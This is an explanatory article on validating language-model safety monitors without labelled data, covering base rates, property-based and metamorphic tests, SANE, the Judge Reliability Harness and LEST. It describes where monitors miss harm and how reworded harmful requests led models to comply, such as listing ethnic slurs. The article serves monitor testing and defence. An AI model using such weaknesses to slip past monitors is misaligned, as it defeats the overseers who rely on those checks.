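# Validating LLM Safety Monitors Without Labelled Data: Property Tests, Synthetic Cases and Red-Teaming

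## What a safety monitor does and why labels may be missing

A safety monitor is a program that reads what a large language model writes and scores or flags it for risk. Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Operators place monitors between a chatbot and its users to block harmful replies, or run them over stored conversations to find out how often something went wrong. Many monitors are themselves language models and make mistakes, so an operator has to know how good a monitor is before relying on it.

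Operators usually test a safety monitor by running it on examples with reference labels, which are trusted judgements, typically from people, of whether each output is harmful. They then count how often the monitor disagrees with the labels. Such labels may not exist for a new language, an unusual sector, a new type of harm or a stream of private messages. Without them, operators can still learn a good deal about a monitor, but only indirectly, and each indirect method can give a false impression in its own way.

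### From text to alarm

Most monitors see the user's message as well as the reply, because a reply such as "yes, that's a normal amount" means little without the question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) includes a typical instruction for such a monitor. It lists the unsafe categories, provides the conversation so far, and tells the model to assess only the chatbot's last message. The model must write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the violated categories on the second. A language model that gives verdicts under a written policy or rubric like this is called a judge. Some purpose-built monitors return more than a verdict. Among those described in *TRACE* (2026), Octopus adds a numerical safety score and an explanation, and Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard adds a risk category and an explanation.

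A safety monitor needs a threshold to turn its score into an action. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a very simple version. At each step of a conversation, a second model estimates the probability that the text so far is safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this probability drops below a fixed number λ. The alarm can halt the reply, call in a stronger checker or send the conversation to a human reviewer. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bangla that reads users' prompts before the chatbot answers them, has two thresholds. It refuses a prompt when the estimated probability that the prompt is unsafe reaches 0.43, and otherwise sends it for review when no category gets a probability above 0.55. It also has a second setting that refuses at 0.35, for operators who want to catch more unsafe prompts.

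Choosing these numbers normally takes labels too. The *BanglaVeilGuard* team used 348 labelled examples. Schirmer and colleagues choose λ by a rule that keeps the false-alarm rate, on average, at or below a tolerated level ε. They take the largest λ for which

n/(n+1) · R(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ ε,

where R(λ) is the false-alarm rate on n labelled examples. The guarantee assumes that the examples come from the same distribution as the live traffic. With ε at 1%, the rule needs 99 labelled examples even if not one of them sets off a false alarm. So an operator without labels has two problems: an error rate that nobody has measured, and a threshold that somebody guessed or copied from another deployment.

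### Four outcomes and a rare harm

A monitor can flag a harmful reply or pass a harmless one, and both are correct. It can also miss a harmful reply, or raise a false alarm on a harmless one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, a test set for monitors, use the two standard error rates:

- miss rate = harmful outputs that the monitor does not flag / all harmful outputs
- false-alarm rate = harmless outputs that the monitor flags / all harmless outputs

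Recall is one minus the miss rate. By definition, neither rate depends on how common harm is, but the workload of the people who read the flags depends heavily on it.

Consider an invented example. A public health authority runs a chatbot that answers residents' questions about symptoms, medicines and vaccinations, and it has just opened the service in a language for which no safety test set exists. The chatbot writes 200,000 replies a month. Suppose that 0.1% of them are harmful (a wrong dose, say, or advice to wait at home with signs of a stroke); this share is the base rate. Suppose also that the monitor has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, which the authority, having no labels, does not know. A month then looks like this:

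| Invented example | Monitor flags | Monitor does not flag | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful replies | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless replies | 1,998 | 197,802 | 199,800 |
| Total | 2,158 | 197,842 | 200,000 |

Staff who review the 2,158 flags find 160 harmful replies, so the precision, the share of flags that are right, is 7.4%. The accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 98.98%. A monitor that never flags anything has an accuracy of 99.9%, so accuracy is nearly worthless for a rare harm. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of harmful and of harmless outputs that the monitor classifies correctly, at least ranks the two monitors sensibly, with 89.5% for the first and 50% for the one that never flags anything.

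With base rate b, recall r and false-alarm rate f, precision is br / (br + (1 − b)f). The same invented monitor would have a precision of 98.8% on a test set that is half harmful, like the one by Yang and colleagues, and 87.4% at a base rate of 8%. Expecting the higher figure to hold on live traffic is the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour in advance, corrects for this by restating precision at a base rate of 8%. No monitor in the test met both conditions of its lenient standard, a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%. The 8% is a stand-in taken from the share of user queries that are malicious, and it is 80 times the base rate in the invented example.

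The health authority could require a higher score before the monitor flags anything, but a stricter threshold usually lowers recall as well as false alarms. For half of its flags to be right, the invented monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.08% with its recall unchanged. Switching to another model may not help. Yang and colleagues tried 22 language models as monitors and found a consistent trade-off between misses and false alarms.

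It is unclear whether 0.1% is a realistic base rate, because published figures vary widely. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that around 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and harmful replies to those messages would be rarer still. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real conversations from five chatbot services, has toxic replies in 3.0% to 5.8% of conversations, depending on the detection method. Without labels, even the base rate has to be estimated with detectors whose error rates are unknown. If the invented health authority counted every flagged reply as harmful, it would estimate that 1.08% of replies were harmful, nearly eleven times the true share.

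*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports that a word list for hateful language produced a raw prevalence of 0.010%, but when a language-model judge checked a sample of the flagged messages, it confirmed only 1.3% of them. The researchers excluded the category from their interpretation. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) relays a similar warning from OpenAI that when events are this rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported numbers.

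### Why nobody has the labels

Labels are often missing only because nobody has yet spent the money and time to make them. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gap in Norwegian, where a public agency may still have to choose between chatbot models. NorEval, a collection of 24 Norwegian datasets, doesn't cover safety, and the multilingual safety benchmarks don't include Norwegian.

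Until then, an error rate measured in English or in another sector may be a poor guide. In results from Schirmer and colleagues, a monitor trained on one dataset's own training examples caught nearly all the harmful outputs in that dataset. Llama Guard, a general-purpose monitor, caught under 80% in a set of conversations where people had deliberately tried to draw out harmful replies. Both the monitor and the data differ, so these results do not isolate a cause, but neither figure would have been a reliable estimate of the other.

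Sometimes examples exist, but a service contract prohibits storing the traffic or having people review it. The operator can then see the monitor's verdicts but cannot check them. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) call this an observability gap. The gap is serious when monitors miss as much as the three in their tests on public data, which missed between 46% and 59% of what they should have flagged.

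Rare failures are hard to measure even when experts label hundreds of cases. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with a mental-health chatbot, looking for cases in which a user showed suicidal thoughts or self-injury and neither the safety classifier nor the chatbot offered crisis resources. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations without knowing what the automatic systems had decided. The study reports an upper bound using the "rule of three", which says that if n random cases contain no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 600 conversations, that bound is 0.5%.

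The same bound would be useless to the invented health authority. Harmful replies make up only 0.1% of its traffic, so even a monitor that missed all of them would stay well under 0.5%. A random sample of 600 replies would contain no harmful replies about 55% of the time. Reading the flagged replies takes much less work, but it reveals only the precision. The 40 misses are among the 197,842 unflagged replies, roughly one in 4,950. *Beyond Simulations* narrowed the search by running a judge four times over part of its data and sending psychologists any conversation that the judge had flagged at least once and the classifier had not. This keeps the work manageable, but it finds only the misses that the judge can detect.

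Informed people also disagree about whether some outputs are harmful, and collecting more labels for these outputs mostly measures the disagreement. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested each chatbot in 150 conversations in which a user with suicidal thoughts turns down a suggestion to seek help. The researchers held that no single reply is correct at that point, so instead of grading replies as right or wrong, they counted how often specific behaviours occurred, such as the chatbot dropping its referral after the refusal. Anyone validating a monitor can do the same, since two clinicians may agree that a reply contains no referral but disagree about whether leaving it out did harm.

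Such disagreement tends to be missing from test sets. For one category, in which a model games its task, Yang and colleagues kept an example only if two experts both called it misbehaviour. This is sensible, but an error rate measured on those examples covers only the clear cases.

### The oracle problem

Software engineers faced this difficulty long before language models existed. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program "non-testable" if it is impossible or impractical to tell whether its output is right. Scientific programs are often non-testable because people write them to find answers they don't already have.

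In their 2015 survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting one. They also define the ground truth, a purely conceptual oracle that always gives the right answer, and add that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. When no automatic oracle is adequate, a person has to judge the behaviour as a last resort.

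A safety monitor tries to act as an oracle for the chatbot, judging whether its outputs are right. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. A miss is therefore a failure of soundness, and a false alarm is a failure of completeness. Both definitions depend on the ground truth, so whoever validates the monitor faces the oracle problem again, this time for the monitor's verdicts.

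Testers get around this problem with partial oracles, which give an answer for only some inputs. Someone who cannot verify a program's value for the sine of 1.3 can still check that the program returns the same value for the sine of π − 1.3. If the two values differ, at least one is wrong, although the tester does not learn which. A rule like this, which links the outputs for two related inputs, is called a metamorphic relation. Similarly, a monitor should give the same verdict on a reply and on a paraphrase that leaves the harm unchanged.

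### Three kinds of evidence

A metamorphic relation is a necessary condition, so a violation counts against the monitor, but passing any number of these tests does not show that its verdicts are right. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) base their evaluation in *Scalable Delphi* on the same principle. They have panels of language models estimate risks that nobody can measure directly, such as an attacker's chance of success against a defended target. With no true values for comparison, they check the estimates against two conditions that any reliable estimator must meet. The estimates must be accurate on similar questions with known answers, and they must get better when the panel receives relevant information and worse when it loses it. Failing either condition disqualifies the estimator. Agreement with human experts is only supporting evidence, and an estimator can disagree with them without being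 disqualified, since experts also make mistakes.

With two leading models, the panels' estimated success rates correlated strongly with the recorded rates (0.91 to 0.98) on three cybersecurity benchmarks. On two of those benchmarks, the correlation fell below zero when the researchers hid the names of the benchmark and of the AI systems in it, so the estimates did depend on the evidence. Lorenz and Fritz still hold that none of this can provide final proof.

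Testing necessary conditions suits safety monitors. For example, a monitor should give a paraphrase the same verdict as the original text. But a useless monitor that never flags anything would pass every test that requires an unchanged verdict, so the conditions must also include some that require the verdict to change.

A tester can learn more from cases whose correct label follows from how they were made. For example, multiplying the dose in a correct reply about a painkiller by ten makes the reply harmful, so nobody has to label it. Yang and colleagues built part of their test set similarly. They added misleading cues to questions and kept only the cases in which the same model answered correctly without the cue but gave the suggested wrong answer with it.

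Constructed cases give real miss and false-alarm rates, but only for the cases somebody thought to make. An experiment by Yang and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that these rates carry over to harm that arises on its own. They trained a small model as a monitor on 153,581 examples of known and fairly easy-to-construct behaviour, and the improvement was largely limited to similar kinds of misbehaviour. The experiment is about training, so it applies to testing only by analogy, but it suggests that constructed misbehaviour differs from subtler misbehaviour in ways that matter for monitoring.

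Without labels, an operator can estimate a monitor's error rate on live traffic only by making assumptions. If three or more monitors read the same replies and make errors independently, the operator can estimate each one's error rate from the pattern of agreement among them. If a monitor's mistakes on labelled data from elsewhere resemble its mistakes on live traffic, the operator can train a second model on the labelled data to predict them. Either estimate may look precise even when its assumption is false. For example, if all the monitors miss unsafe replies in the same dialect, the agreement-based estimate will count their shared misses as correct verdicts. The operator usually cannot rule this out without labels.

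### Instrumental and construct validity

Good results on all of these would still not show what the monitor's score measures. Gautam and colleagues distinguish two kinds of validity. Instrumental validity is evidence that a score responds to real differences in what it measures, rather than to noise or the measuring apparatus. Construct validity is evidence that the score measures the harm that matters in the deployment.

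Their own instrument scores whole chatbot models, using a model that generates the questions and a judge that grades the answers. For instrumental validity, they require the score to separate a safe model from a deliberately unsafe one, depend mostly on the model under test, and stabilise over repeated runs. They consider instrumental validity necessary but not sufficient for any claim about a deployment. They leave construct validity to people who know the domain.

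The invented health chatbot shows how much the two can differ. Suppose its monitor reliably flags wrong doses and gives the same verdict when the wording changes or the check is rerun, so its instrumental validity for wrong doses is good. Now suppose that most of the injuries come from polite, factually correct replies that talk people out of seeing a doctor, and that the authority's policy doesn't mention such replies. The monitor would pass every test based on the policy but miss most of the harm. Human labels would not necessarily have helped, because annotators working from the same policy would have marked those replies as harmless.

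## Turning the policy into tests, and checking that the tests are sound

A written policy is enough to start testing a monitor, because each rule implies statements about the verdicts the monitor should give. If the invented health authority forbids recommending doses above the limit in a medicine's leaflet, its monitor should flag a reply that recommends twice the limit, whoever asked and however the chatbot phrased it. A tester can check thousands of such statements without any labelled replies. But testers sometimes write statements that don't follow from the policy, and the programs that generate test texts make mistakes, and both kinds of error look like failures of the monitor.

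### Properties and counterexamples

Property-based testing checks a program against general statements about its behaviour instead of against known answers. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) described the tool that made it popular, a small Haskell library. The tester states a property that must hold for every input of a given kind. For example, reversing a list twice must give back the original list. The tool then runs the program on random inputs, 100 by default. If the property fails for one, the tool prints that input as a counterexample.

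In the notation of Vikram, Lemieux and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, the tester wants to know whether

P(x, f(x)) is true for every x in X,

where f is the program, X is the set of possible inputs and P is the property. For a safety monitor, x is a conversation and f(x) is the verdict or score. Nobody can try every x, so the tester writes a generator that draws inputs from X at random.

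Short counterexamples are easier to diagnose, so the tool that Claessen and Hughes describe starts with small inputs and gradually allows larger ones. Later tools also shrink a failing input, deleting or simplifying parts of it while the failure persists. Suppose the invented health monitor fails to flag a 180-word reply that recommends ten times the permitted dose. The tester deletes one sentence at a time, keeping each deletion only if the dose is still wrong and the monitor still doesn't flag the reply. If this leaves only the sentence with the wrong dose and "Always read the leaflet", and the monitor flags the dose once the leaflet sentence is removed, the tester has learned that a routine disclaimer can stop the monitor from flagging a dangerous dose.

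A counterexample shows that a program violates a property, but the error may be in either one. Claessen and Hughes give an example in which the property is wrong. It states that reversing two joined lists gives the same result as reversing each list and joining the results in the same order. The tool refutes this on its first attempt, with the lists (2) and (−2, 1). Reversing the joined list gives (1, −2, 2), but joining the reversed lists gives (2, 1, −2). The reversing function works correctly, so the tester has to fix the property.

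Passing tests can mislead too, if the generator mostly produces inputs on which little can go wrong. Claessen and Hughes show this with a function that inserts a number into a sorted list. All 100 tests pass, but 81 of the lists have at most one element, because a short random list is much more likely to be sorted than a long one. They fix this with a generator that produces only sorted lists. Tests on live traffic have the same weakness. If the invented authority paraphrases 1,000 random replies to see whether the verdicts stay the same, it can expect only one to be harmful, so the tests would provide almost no evidence about harmful replies.

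### Three types of test for text

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted these ideas to programs that process language. Their method, CheckList, is a grid with capabilities in the rows, such as handling negation, names or typing errors, and three types of test in the columns:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known labels, all aimed at one behaviour.
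- An invariance test changes an input in a way that should leave the output the same, such as replacing one place name with another.
- A directional expectation test changes an input in a way that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

Invariance and directional tests are metamorphic relations, so they work on unlabelled text. Minimum functionality tests need labels, but the tester supplies them by writing the examples. For example, one template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a noun produces many sentences, all negative.

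Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment analysers this way, which classify text as positive, negative or neutral. In one directional test, they added phrases such as "You are lame" to tweets about airlines and counted a failure if the predicted sentiment rose by more than 0.1. Google's commercial service failed in 34.6% of cases. In an invariance test that swapped only place names, its prediction changed in 20.8% of cases. A research model based on BERT, an early language model, was 92.7% accurate on a standard labelled test set but failed on 84.8% of sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". So even where labels exist, these tests can reveal weaknesses that are not apparent from a high average score.

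### Five properties from one rule

Suppose the invented health authority's policy contains this rule: *a reply must not recommend more of a medicine than the approved leaflet allows for the person who will take it*. Take an imaginary painkiller with a limit of 4,000 mg a day for adults and a lower one for children. The rule gives at least five properties:

1. **Minimum functionality:** the monitor flags a one-sentence reply that recommends 8,000 mg a day to an adult, and doesn't flag the same sentence with 2,000 mg.
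2. **Invariance to notation:** writing the same dose in grams or in words doesn't change the verdict.
3. **Invariance to personal details:** changing the user's name or home town doesn't change the verdict.
4. **Direction of the dose:** raising the recommended dose, with everything else the same, doesn't lower the risk score.
5. **Direction of the patient's age:** changing the patient in the question from an adult to a small child, with the reply unchanged, doesn't lower the risk score.

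The labels for the minimum functionality test come from the leaflet, and testing the other properties requires no labels. Later sections cover flip rates, which measure how often invariance fails, and severity ladders, which extend a directional test over several steps.

Small changes in wording can make such properties false. For example, "doubling the dose makes a harmless reply harmful" doesn't follow from the rule, because doubling 1,000 mg gives a dose that the leaflet still allows. Rewriting the dose as a number of tablets keeps the dose the same only if the reply also states the tablets' strength. The property about raising the dose also depends on the rest of the policy. If another rule forbids doses that are too small to work, as might make sense for antibiotics, a higher dose can make a reply safer.

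Vikram and colleagues call a test sound if it asserts only what must be true. They also measure whether a test can detect anything, by altering the program to break a documented property and checking that the test fails. The health authority could do this by removing all numbers from the text before it reaches the monitor. If the dose tests still pass, they can't detect a monitor that ignores doses.

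Writing good properties takes time, and early language models were of limited help. Vikram and colleagues gave three of them the documentation for 40 Python functions. The best, GPT-4, wrote correct tests for 21% of the properties in the documentation.

### Fixed tests and tailored tests

Ready-made tests avoid much of this work. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that applies a fixed set of tests to any language-model judge. The tool changes a reply's layout, paraphrases it, and makes it longer or shorter, none of which should change the verdict. It also rewrites replies so that the correct label flips, reruns identical inputs, and writes new examples for each level of a grading scale. For AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, one model plans edits to the record of a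 task and another makes them. A validator model can check whether the generated texts have the intended labels, and people can then accept, edit or reject each one.

Human review mattered most for the agent tests. Reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16 records into which the tool should have introduced a violation, but only 2 of the 16 it should have made compliant. Dev and colleagues attribute this mainly to the safety guardrails of GPT-4o, the model that did the rewriting. This is a problem for validating safety monitors, because measuring misses requires harmful cases, which a safety-trained model may write badly.

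For text replies, Dev and colleagues used only about ten original examples per benchmark, partly to keep the cost and the reviewing manageable. Even if a judge passes ten out of ten independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 26%. Failures are also hard to interpret. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about misuse that threatens public safety, the four judges on average gave the intended verdict for only half of the replies that had been rewritten to flip the correct label. The score alone can't show whether the judges were poor or the rewrites hadn't changed the correct label. The reviewers saw nothing to correct in the rewrites, which suggests that the judges were at fault.

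Using a fixed set of tests also assumes that a change should affect every judge's score in the same way. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) point out in *SANE* that layout may be irrelevant when judging factual faithfulness but relevant when judging professionalism. Extra detail should lower a score for concision but can raise a score for coverage. *SANE* therefore uses an AI agent to derive the tests for each judge separately.

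SANE starts from six requirements for scorers in general. Ludwick and Hsiao give a toxicity example only for monotonicity, so the other examples in this table are illustrations, based on the usual meanings of the terms:

| Requirement | Usual meaning | Example for a toxicity scorer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monotonicity | Adding more of the measured quality does not lower the score | A neutral text does not score lower after someone adds a belittling sentence |
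| Subadditivity | A combined text scores no more than the sum of its parts | Two rude comments that score 0.2 and 0.3 alone score at most 0.5 together |
| Repeatability | The same input gets the same score each time | Ten runs on one insult give nearly equal scores |
| Robustness | Irrelevant changes leave the score nearly unchanged | A typing error in a threat does not lower its score |
| Dynamic range | Scores spread out when the texts really differ | A polite note, a mild insult and a violent threat get clearly different scores |
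| Calibration | Scores mean what they claim to mean | About 80% of the comments that score 0.8 are toxic |

Not all of these are safe to apply mechanically. Subadditivity, for example, can be false for toxicity. "A new family has moved in next door" and "Lock up your silver" may each be harmless alone, but together they are an insult, so the pair should get a high score. Checking calibration on live traffic requires labels. Without them, a tester can only check it on texts made to have a known grade, which may not resemble the traffic.

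The SANE agent reads the scorer's written specification, its implementation and some representative texts. It lists the capabilities that the scorer needs and works out how the requirements apply to each one. From this it produces a set of recipes, which each specify a change to make to a text and the expected relation between the scores before and after. It then applies each recipe to actual texts.

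In the toxicity example, the capability is recognising toxicity without swear words, and the recipe adds belittling but profanity-free language to a neutral text. The agent starts with a note about an energy audit programme and adds a remark that a residents' association functions at roughly the level of a daycare room. The scorer passes if

s(with the addition) ≥ s(original) − ε,

where s is the toxicity score and ε allows for random variation. A list of banned words would miss the insult completely but still pass, because its score would stay the same and the relation only rules out a fall.

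### Three ways for a test to be invalid

Ludwick and Hsiao ask three questions about each generated test:

- **Alignment (A):** do the recipe and its expected relation agree with what the scorer should measure?
- **Realisation (Z):** does the generated text contain the change that the recipe describes?
- **Applicability (I):** does the expected relation apply to this particular text?

In the invented health example, a recipe that requires a flag whenever the dose doubles fails on alignment. A test fails on realisation if the agent was supposed to write an excessive dose but wrote a safe one. A test can also fail on applicability. Suppose a recipe raises the dose above the limit and expects the verdict to change from harmless to harmful. If the original reply already recommends the medicine to someone who is allergic to it, the monitor should flag both versions, so the expected change doesn't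 apply.

A test is valid, written J, only if all three answers are yes. The probability that a randomly chosen test is valid is therefore

Pr(J) = Pr(A) · Pr(Z | A) · Pr(I | A, Z),

where Pr(Z | A) is the share of tests with the intended change among those with an aligned recipe, and Pr(I | A, Z) is the share to which the relation applies among those that meet both earlier conditions. Separating the factors tells the tester what to repair. A low Pr(A) means that the recipes misread the policy, while a low Pr(Z | A) means that the model writing the texts isn't following the recipes.

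Ludwick and Hsiao used this accounting to compare SANE with the Judge Reliability Harness on scorers for faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Claude Opus 5 wrote the tests for both systems from the same 1,200 examples, drawn from collections of news, interview and meeting summaries. GPT-5.2 answered each validity question three times, and the majority answer counted. No person reviewed the tests. A recipe became a validated test family if at least six of its ten sampled cases were valid.

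| Result | SANE | Judge Reliability Harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate pairs of scorer and recipe | 133 | 35 |
| Alignment, Pr(A) | 0.812 | 0.714 |
| Realisation, given alignment | 0.708 | 0.860 |
| Applicability, given both | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| Valid cases, Pr(J) | 0.568 | 0.606 |
| Validated test families | 77 | 21 |
| Families that detected a fault | 31 | 10 |

Around four in ten potential test cases were invalid under either system. SANE had more validated families because it proposed many more recipes, while the Judge Reliability Harness applied the same seven recipes to every scorer. SANE also found faults in all five scorers, including the toxicity and professionalism scorers, in which the Judge Reliability Harness found none.

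The size of SANE's lead depends on how strict the validation is. If all ten sampled cases must be valid, SANE has 22 validated families against 14, and 8 families that detected a fault against 7. The fault counts may also include some noise, because Ludwick and Hsiao ran each scorer only once per input and counted a family as detecting a fault if even one valid case broke its relation. The tolerance ε should absorb small variations, but an unusually unstable score could still count as a fault.

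They also checked whether the tests could identify the better judges. They ranked 11 language models by how often each passed the faithfulness tests, then by how well each separated faithful from unfaithful texts in FaithBench, a human-labelled dataset. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.852 for SANE's tests and 0.100 for the Judge Reliability Harness's. Even with only 11 models, a correlation as high as SANE's is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0015). The comparison is somewhat uneven because SANE had 165 valid faithfulness tests and the other system had 55.

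This is good evidence that tailored tests can help an operator choose between judges, at least for faithfulness. Ludwick and Hsiao didn't make this comparison for toxicity or the other criteria. A correct ranking also doesn't provide a miss rate, since the best of 11 judges may still miss a large share of the harm.

The validity figures depend on GPT-5.2's judgements. Asking the model three times reduces random errors, but if it misinterprets a criterion, all three answers are likely to be wrong in the same way. Ludwick and Hsiao acknowledge that human annotators would provide an independent estimate of these errors. Such errors are a realistic concern because language-model judges have approved a flawed test set before, as a later section describes.

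### Rules that no test reaches

Even valid tests may miss part of a policy. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) measured such gaps for system cards, the documents where AI developers describe how their models behave. In their framework, LEST, they treat each documented safety claim as a specification and look for tests that could contradict it.

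A program extracted 178 candidate statements from sections related to self-harm, violence and bias in the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Three researchers then decided independently which statements were claims about the model and which of those claims an outsider could test by sending prompts. They found 56 claims, of which 29 were testable. Most of the other 27 concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that an outsider couldn't repeat.

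The researchers next looked for suitable tests among 97 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. They matched a request to a claim only if at least two researchers thought the response to the request would provide evidence about the claim. This left 12 of the 29 testable claims without a test, although the benchmark covered the same broad subjects.

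The researchers also had to decide what would count as evidence against each claim. One claim was that the models would occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts, so compliance would be consistent with it. They judged that a switch from refusing to complying would be evidence against only 11 of the 29 claims, and 9 of those 11 had a matching request.

Some of these decisions are debatable. One claim is that Claude Opus 4.8 doesn't produce unfair or stereotyped outputs, but it comes from a passage about a particular question-answering test of bias. Moshood and colleagues counted it as a counterexample when a rewritten request led the model to list ethnic slurs. A developer could object that the claim was only about the question-answering test. Rerunning tests won't settle this disagreement, because it is about alignment.

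An operator can apply the same procedure to its own policy, or to a supplier's description of a monitor. Each rule then has one of four results: nobody can test it from outside, it is testable but has no test, its tests found no violation, or its tests found at least one. In the third case, Moshood and colleagues report "no counterexample observed" rather than calling the claim verified. Listing results by rule shows gaps that a single pass rate for the whole policy would hide. The invented health authority, for example, might have thousands of tests for its dose rule and none for its rule against discouraging vaccination.

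### When a violation is the test's fault

LEST then rewrites the harmful requests to test whether a model still refuses when the wording changes. It makes seven kinds of change, including substituting synonyms, paraphrasing and replacing one identity group with another. Moshood and colleagues sent 1,836 rewritten requests to both models. Three automatic safety classifiers labelled the responses by majority vote, and in 312 cases a model had apparently refused the original request but complied with the rewritten one.

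People who read all 312 confirmed only 19, or 6.1%. In 159 cases the rewrite had lost the harmful intent of the original, so the model had no reason to refuse. The researchers checked the responses in the 135 cases where the intent had survived or was unclear, and in 94 of these the model hadn't really complied and the classifiers had mislabelled the response. The 19 confirmed cases still contradict 6 of the 9 claims for which the researchers had a relevant test.

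In a separate sample of 150 rewrites, people found that 89.3% preserved the harmful intent. Among the 312 apparent failures, only 28.2% did. Flawed tests fail more often than sound ones, so they are overrepresented among the failures.

The invented health authority could run into the same effect. Suppose it tests its monitor on 1,000 pairs of replies and paraphrases, of which 900 are sound and 100 accidentally change the dose. If the verdict changes in 2% of the sound pairs and 60% of the flawed ones, the authority counts 18 + 60 = 78 violations. Only the 18 from sound pairs (23%) are monitor errors. The authority would report a violation rate of 7.8%, nearly four times the true rate of 2%.

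Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks, including 11 for content moderation and 10 for toxicity detection. They ran 36 of the relations on three language models, in over 560,000 tests covering question answering, logical inference, sentiment analysis and identifying relations between entities. On average, 18% of the tests reported a violation. (Ludwick and Hsiao say the study used 38 relations and four models, but the original paper gives 36 and three.)

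Cho and colleagues read more than 900 of the violations and judged 62% to be real faults and 38% to be false alarms. They sampled equally from each combination of model, task and relation, so these percentages don't describe all the violations in the experiment. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), their companion paper on the testing tool, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task.

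They write a metamorphic relation as an implication, which helps to explain the false alarms:

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)),

where Rᵢ is the relation between the inputs, such as "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁", and Rₒ is the relation that should then hold between the outputs. If x₂ isn't really a paraphrase, the implication requires nothing of the outputs, and a difference between them is no fault. Such faulty input changes were the commonest cause of false alarms. In one case, a program that was supposed to introduce a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul", which is barely recognisable.

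Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. In question answering, for instance, the comparison program sometimes counted two ways of saying that the answer was unknown as different answers. The logical inference task, which had three fixed answers, had no false alarms of this type. A monitor that returns only fixed verdicts, such as "safe" or "unsafe", also avoids them, so its testers should worry mainly about the rewritten texts.

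Rerunning a failed test is a poor way to find out whether it is sound. Cho and colleagues reran failed tests until each had ten results. Of the real faults they had identified by hand, 21% failed all ten times, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by faulty input changes. This makes sense, because a badly rewritten text is just as bad on every run. An operator who kept only the most consistent failures could end up with a larger share of flawed tests.

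Because the datasets had labels, Cho and colleagues could also count the wrong answers that passed. The original answer was wrong but the relation held in about 27% of the tests, and both the answer and the relation failed in about 10%. The relation therefore failed for only around a quarter of the wrong answers. A model that makes the same mistake on both versions of a text passes the test.

The most direct remedy for false alarms is to have people read the failed tests, which are usually a small fraction of the total. For each failed pair, a reader checks whether the text contains the intended change and whether the policy requires the expected verdict. These checks take some judgement, and in LEST the readers agreed only moderately on the 312 cases, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.557, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

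Reading only the failed pairs also misses flawed tests among those that passed. A paraphrase may have accidentally made a harmful reply harmless, and a monitor that still flags it is wrong but passes because its verdict hasn't changed. The hypothetical authority could read all 78 failed pairs and a random sample of the 922 that passed, then estimate how many tests are sound and what share of those the monitor fails.

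## Changes that should not alter the verdict

The simplest invariance test uses pairs of texts that mean the same thing. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the monitor gives the two texts different verdicts. A high flip rate proves that a monitor makes many mistakes, but a monitor with a low flip rate may also make many.

### Running the test

The procedure has five steps:

1. **Choose source texts.** Random live traffic contains very few harmful replies, so the tester adds replies that the monitor has flagged, replies that scored just below the threshold, and some cases made to be harmful.
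2. **Make equivalent versions.** A person or a language model rewrites each reply. The user's question and everything else that the monitor reads stay the same.
3. **Filter the versions.** A second reader, or another model, removes rewrites that changed the meaning.
4. **Measure jitter.** The tester runs the monitor several times on identical texts and counts how often two runs disagree.
5. **Count flips.** The tester runs the monitor on each rewrite and compares the verdict with the one for the source text.

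In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) applied most of this procedure to guard models, which are language models built as monitors. They used a small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to rephrase each response and then to reject rewrites that had changed the meaning.

Filtering accurately is hard. When Pinneri and Louizos tried their filter on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were very similar according to the ratings. Requiring at least 98% confidence raised this to 92%, but the filter then accepted just 6.5% of the very similar pairs. It probably does better on real paraphrases, because only about a quarter of the pairs in this test were very similar.

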